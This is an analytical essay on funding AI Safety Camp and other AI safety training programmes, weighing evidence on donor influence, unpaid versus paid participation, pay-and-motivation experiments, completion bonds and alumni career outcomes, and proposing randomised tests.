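Smaller donors considered what other donors were doing. Austin Chen of Manifund, the website where the camp raised much of its money, gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because it was unclear why other donors weren't keen. Chen also disliked the camp's projects to stop or pause AI. A donor named Jason offered $500 if others together offered about thirty times as much. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who gave $5,500, was inclined to ignore the usual funders, who he thought had repeatedly been wrong about the camp. When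 donors are influenced by each other's decisions, one refusal by a respected assessor can cost a project much more money than the grant it failed to get.

### Money for individuals

By late 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. Its managers had decided to step back, and they believed donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended. EA Funds, which hosted the fund, has launched a new one focused mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. The new fund also supports areas such as forecasting and field-building, which includes training programmes.

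The old fund was useful to newcomers because it made small grants. The camp's list of money raised by its past projects includes six grants from the fund, four of them for $10,000 or less. Most of SFF's grants on the same list were for $50,000 or more. Bushnaq's research project began at the camp and continued on Long-Term Future Fund grants until it moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that could employ him.

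Someone who finishes an unpaid project now and needs a few months' rent to continue can apply to the new fund, seek a career-transition grant or appeal to donors on Manifund. The new fund covers most subjects such a person would want to work on, but small grants take a lot of staff time for their size. At five hours per application, a $5,000 grant takes twenty times as much staff time per dollar as a $100,000 one, and an unknown applicant may well take longer to check than an established organisation.

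## What the evidence shows about who is shut out and what pay changes

AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for its tenth edition, 65 per cent more than for the ninth, although most team members in rich countries could expect no stipend. That count leaves out anyone who read the terms and decided not to apply, so donors can't infer from it that people don't need the money. The BBC's *Unpaid internship access 'unfair' to working class, students say* features Erin Cruickshank, a student in Scotland who turned down unpaid opportunities because they would have left her worse off. The application figures don't show how many people, if any, ruled out the camp for the same reason.

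The 65 per cent rise is no better as evidence. MATS, which pays its fellows, received 2,210 applications for summer 2026, 71 per cent more than for the previous cohort, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Growth in both paid and unpaid programmes shows that more people want to work on AI safety, but it can't show how many more would have applied to the camp if it had offered a stipend.

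### Who stays away

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of applications, covers gender and race but not income or class. Among applicants who gave their gender, the share of women rose from 24 per cent in the seventh cohort to 31 per cent in the tenth. In the tenth, 7.0 per cent of women and 8.3 per cent of men met the mentors' standard, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the imbalance was therefore already present among applicants, and a lack of pay would also affect who applies. But MATS is a paid fellowship, so its figures can't show how many women would apply if it stopped paying. The gender figures also leave out more than a third of the tenth cohort's applicants.

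Research on internships has better data on class. *Unpaid and Underpaid Internships* (Holt-White and Cullinane, 2025), written for the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, reports a December 2024 poll of graduates aged 21 to 29. Thirty-seven per cent of graduates from middle-class backgrounds had done an internship that paid nothing or less than the minimum wage, compared with 28 per cent of those from working-class backgrounds. Forty per cent of unpaid interns relied on their parents for money, up from 26 per cent in 2018.

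This is not straightforward evidence that lack of pay keeps people out, because the class gap is proportionally wider for people who had done only paid internships. Overall, 55 per cent of middle-class graduates had done an internship of some kind, compared with 36 per cent of working-class graduates. Subtracting those who had done an unpaid or underpaid internship leaves about 18 per cent and 8 per cent respectively who had done only properly paid ones. Middle-class graduates were therefore 1.3 times as likely to have done an unpaid or underpaid internship, but more than twice as likely to have done only paid ones.

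Something besides pay must be keeping working-class graduates out. A lack of contacts is an obvious candidate, since graduates found only one in ten internships through an open advertisement. Unpaid internships may still contribute, because some people may get their paid internship because they could afford an unpaid one first, and a poll taken at a single moment can't trace that. But the evidence suggests that an employer who started paying interns and kept recruiting through contacts would still get mostly middle-class interns.

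AI Safety Camp advertises its places openly and runs online, so participants do not need personal connections or housing in London. Its class gap is probably smaller than that of internships, though people with second jobs or children could still be largely absent.

The camp could find out by advertising at 60 universities and telling students at a randomly chosen half of them that anyone who needs a stipend will get one. It would ask all applicants about their parents' education, their income and the hours they spend on paid work or caring for someone. If the stipend advertisements drew a larger share of people with little money or time, lack of pay had been keeping them away. If the mix stayed the same, most of the stipends would go to people who would have come anyway. With around 200 applicants in each group, the camp could detect a rise in the share of working-class applicants from 20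 to 35 per cent, but probably not one from 20 to 25.

### Whether money attracts the wrong people

The best experiments on pay and motivation come from governments and charities hiring community workers. In 2011, Mexico's government recruited 350 development agents for some of its poorest and most violent areas. It advertised a wage of 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others.

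J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments, summarises the results in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and 0.09 higher on an index of motivation for public service. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, the paper behind the summary, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) found no evidence that higher pay drew in less motivated people. But applicants answered the motivation questions while trying to get the job, so they had a reason to sound public-spirited, and a stronger one when the job paid 5,000 pesos. The researchers also didn't follow the recruits to see how well they worked.

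*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports the opposite result from Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and sell goods such as soap and salt for a small profit. Everyone saw a leaflet for the same part-time job, but the leaflets stressed different parts of the earnings range. Some said health promoters could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000, and some at least 7,000 (about $2).

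The highest advertised earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. Deserranno thinks the high figure made the job look less useful to the community. When she showed the leaflets to a separate group of women, those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of helping people. Recruits from the low-pay group carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, recruits from the high-pay group were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

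Someone who joined after reading "up to 200,000" and then earned a fraction of it had a good reason to leave, so the quitting may have had little to do with character. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) cites the same 14 points as the effect of earning less than expected.

Their own experiment, in Zambia, mostly avoids this problem. The government was hiring health assistants in 48 districts. Its posters stressed serving the community in half of the districts and a career in the health service in the other half. Neither poster mentioned a wage. Once hired, all the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same things about promotion, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied and been chosen.

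On average, the career posters attracted abler applicants who cared less about helping others. But the ablest of them cared as much as the ablest who answered the community posters, and the selection panels hired mostly from the ablest applicants. Recruits from the districts with career posters made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children in those districts fell by a quarter relative to the other districts.

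Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A person applies if

p × U − c > V

where p is the chance of getting the job, U is what the job would be worth to that person, c is the cost of applying, and V is the value of their best alternative. U includes both money and the satisfaction of helping. Able people usually have good alternatives, so V is high for them, and the ones who apply anyway must get a lot of satisfaction from the work. Adding career prospects raises U for everyone. That brings in people of middling ability who care less, but it also brings in very able people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. An employer who hires only the ablest gets the benefit without the cost, while one who picked names from a hat would get some of each.

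If this carries over to AI safety, the worry about motive applies least to the programmes that pay best. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, so it can attract many half-interested people and still turn them away, provided its selectors can tell who is good. AI Safety Camp is less selective. Its ninth edition had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, and if the tenth was about the same size, it accepted roughly two in five applicants. Generous pay could do more harm there, but $1,000 for fourteen weeks is not generous, and it seems unlikely that anyone would join the camp for the money. In Uganda, the highest advertised figure was nearly 29 times the lowest.

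All three jobs paid something, so none of the experiments compared pay with no pay, and none of the jobs involved research. An AI safety programme could copy the Zambian design by mentioning the stipend in only some of its advertisements, then paying everyone it accepted the same amount. A year later it would compare how many in each group had finished their projects and were still working on AI safety. AI Safety Camp couldn't afford to pay everyone, but a fellowship that already does, such as ERA or LASR Labs, could run the test for almost nothing because it would only need to change its advertisements.

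### Small payments and finishing the work

Payment can also affect people who have already joined. It may weaken their own reasons for doing the work, an effect economists call "motivation crowding-out". A volunteer who gives up Saturdays for a cause may work less hard once paid, especially if the pay is low. The recruitment experiments can't settle this because they were about who applies.

There is some evidence that money helps workers already in a post. The research slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* report that financial incentives and community monitoring both made a difference to public services, while changes to recruitment did little. This counts somewhat against crowding-out, but regular service workers may react differently from volunteers who get a token sum.

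AI Safety Camp believes its stipends help, and called them a commitment device in a funding appeal. The appeal gave no completion rates for participants with and without stipends. It also treated two ways money could keep people on a project as one. A stipend can free up hours by replacing a side job. It can also make leaving expensive, but only if people who drop out lose some of the money.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, gave participants a financial reason to finish without paying them a stipend. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in the 2025 course paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars at the start and got 165 back if they attended at least ten of the fourteen Saturday sessions and completed a project. Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. If TARA kept the two forfeited bonds, it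 took in 300 dollars and paid out 285 in 15-dollar bonuses, so the scheme cost it nothing.

A 90 per cent completion rate is impressive for a course that takes up every Saturday for three months, but with 21 people the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. Everyone paid the bond, so there was no comparison group without one. The weekly in-person meetings may have been the main reason people finished, since those who did thought, on average, that they would have had only a 42 per cent chance of completing the material alone.

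Asking for money up front also makes a course harder to join for people with little money. An organiser who mainly wants people to finish could use a bond and spend the stipend budget on something else, but not if they also want to admit people with no spare money.

A lottery would be a fair way to test stipends. For its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp had no stipend money for up to 78 team members outside low-income countries. With $39,000, it could have picked half of them at random, paid them $1,000 each and compared how many in each half finished. A test of that size would probably detect a rise in completion from 70 to 90 per cent, but not a rise of five points. To find out whether small sums backfire, the camp would need another group paid about $100 each. Paying only some members of a team could cause resentment, so it would be better to pick whole teams at random, even though the test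 would then take more editions.

### What happened to alumni

AI Safety Camp's most persuasive evidence for donors is its count of what alumni went on to do, which came to 43 jobs in AI safety, 10 new organisations and $1.4 million in grants to projects that started at the camp. The camp had 251 participants in its first eight editions and about 410 including the ninth, so 43 jobs is roughly one for every ten participants. Some people may have held more than one of the jobs, and others may have found work without telling the organisers, who said they had not done a comprehensive survey.

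AI Safety Camp lists eleven projects that won grants, and three of them received 83 per cent of the total. One of the three, with $305,000, appears to be a project that Remmelt, one of the camp's organisers, leads. The median project on the list got $30,000, and most of the camp's teams aren't on the list.

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp in January 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned the work and could comment on it before publication. The camp also counts Arb among its successes. Arb disclosed that its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community, and said that Holton had investigated independently. However, the assessment cites Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

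Holton improved on counting successes by following 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions of the camp, including those who had never replied to a survey. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something unconnected with their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience left eight, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton had expected to find almost nobody. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which would be 1.6 per cent of everyone surveyed if no non-respondents agreed. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent.

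The figure of eight careers out of 101 doesn't measure how many the camp caused, because people who apply to it already want to work on AI safety. Many would have kept looking if the camp had rejected them, and eight of Holton's survey respondents said that it had only nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If 8 per cent of participants became researchers, but 5 per cent of equally keen people who didn't get in also did, the camp would have caused three careers per hundred participants. Each would have cost nearly three times the amount calculated from a simple count.

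Arb put the camp's cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, less than the $53,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid someone to train. Arb's figure leaves out the participants' time. If 100 people each work 140 hours and 5 to 10 of them become researchers, as Arb's rates imply, that is 1,400 to 2,800 hours per new researcher. At $15 an hour, this time is worth another $21,000 to $42,000. Participants, including the 90 or more who don't become researchers, bear most of this cost.

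One former participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, which is roughly right on price. If an edition without stipends costs $91,000 in full and 159 people take part, it costs about $570 per participant, and MATS's current stipend alone is 34 times that. But the same person thought that MATS helped its participants more, and nobody has measured how much more.

Other programmes' results have the same weakness. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* mentions full-time job offers for mentees but doesn't give a number. Three people from TARA's first course found part-time roles in AI safety, and a fourth got a place on a research programme. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, more than 80 per cent of respondents in every cohort were working at AI safety organisations, but according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply.

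The camp's record is also an imperfect test of unpaid work, because some participants had stipends and the alumni figures don't separate them from those who didn't. A future edition with no stipends may therefore do worse than past ones, or just as well.

MATS could use records it already has to estimate how a place affects people's careers. For summer 2026, it scored applicants and let roughly the top 600 apply to individual mentors. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off must have been almost equally good, so a later difference between their careers would probably come from the extra chance of a place. Few applicants near the cut-off will have won a place, though, so the difference would be hard to detect. The result would also apply only to a paid fellowship.

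For unpaid projects, a lottery for the last place on each team would work better. Each project lead would name two applicants they would be equally happy to take, and the organisers would pick one at random. Two years later, someone would check how many of those picked and how many of those turned away had paid work in AI safety. The test would need about 134 people in each group to detect a difference between 10 per cent and 2 per cent. With 27 projects an edition, AI Safety Camp would take five years to reach that number, but SPAR, which offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, could reach it in about one round.
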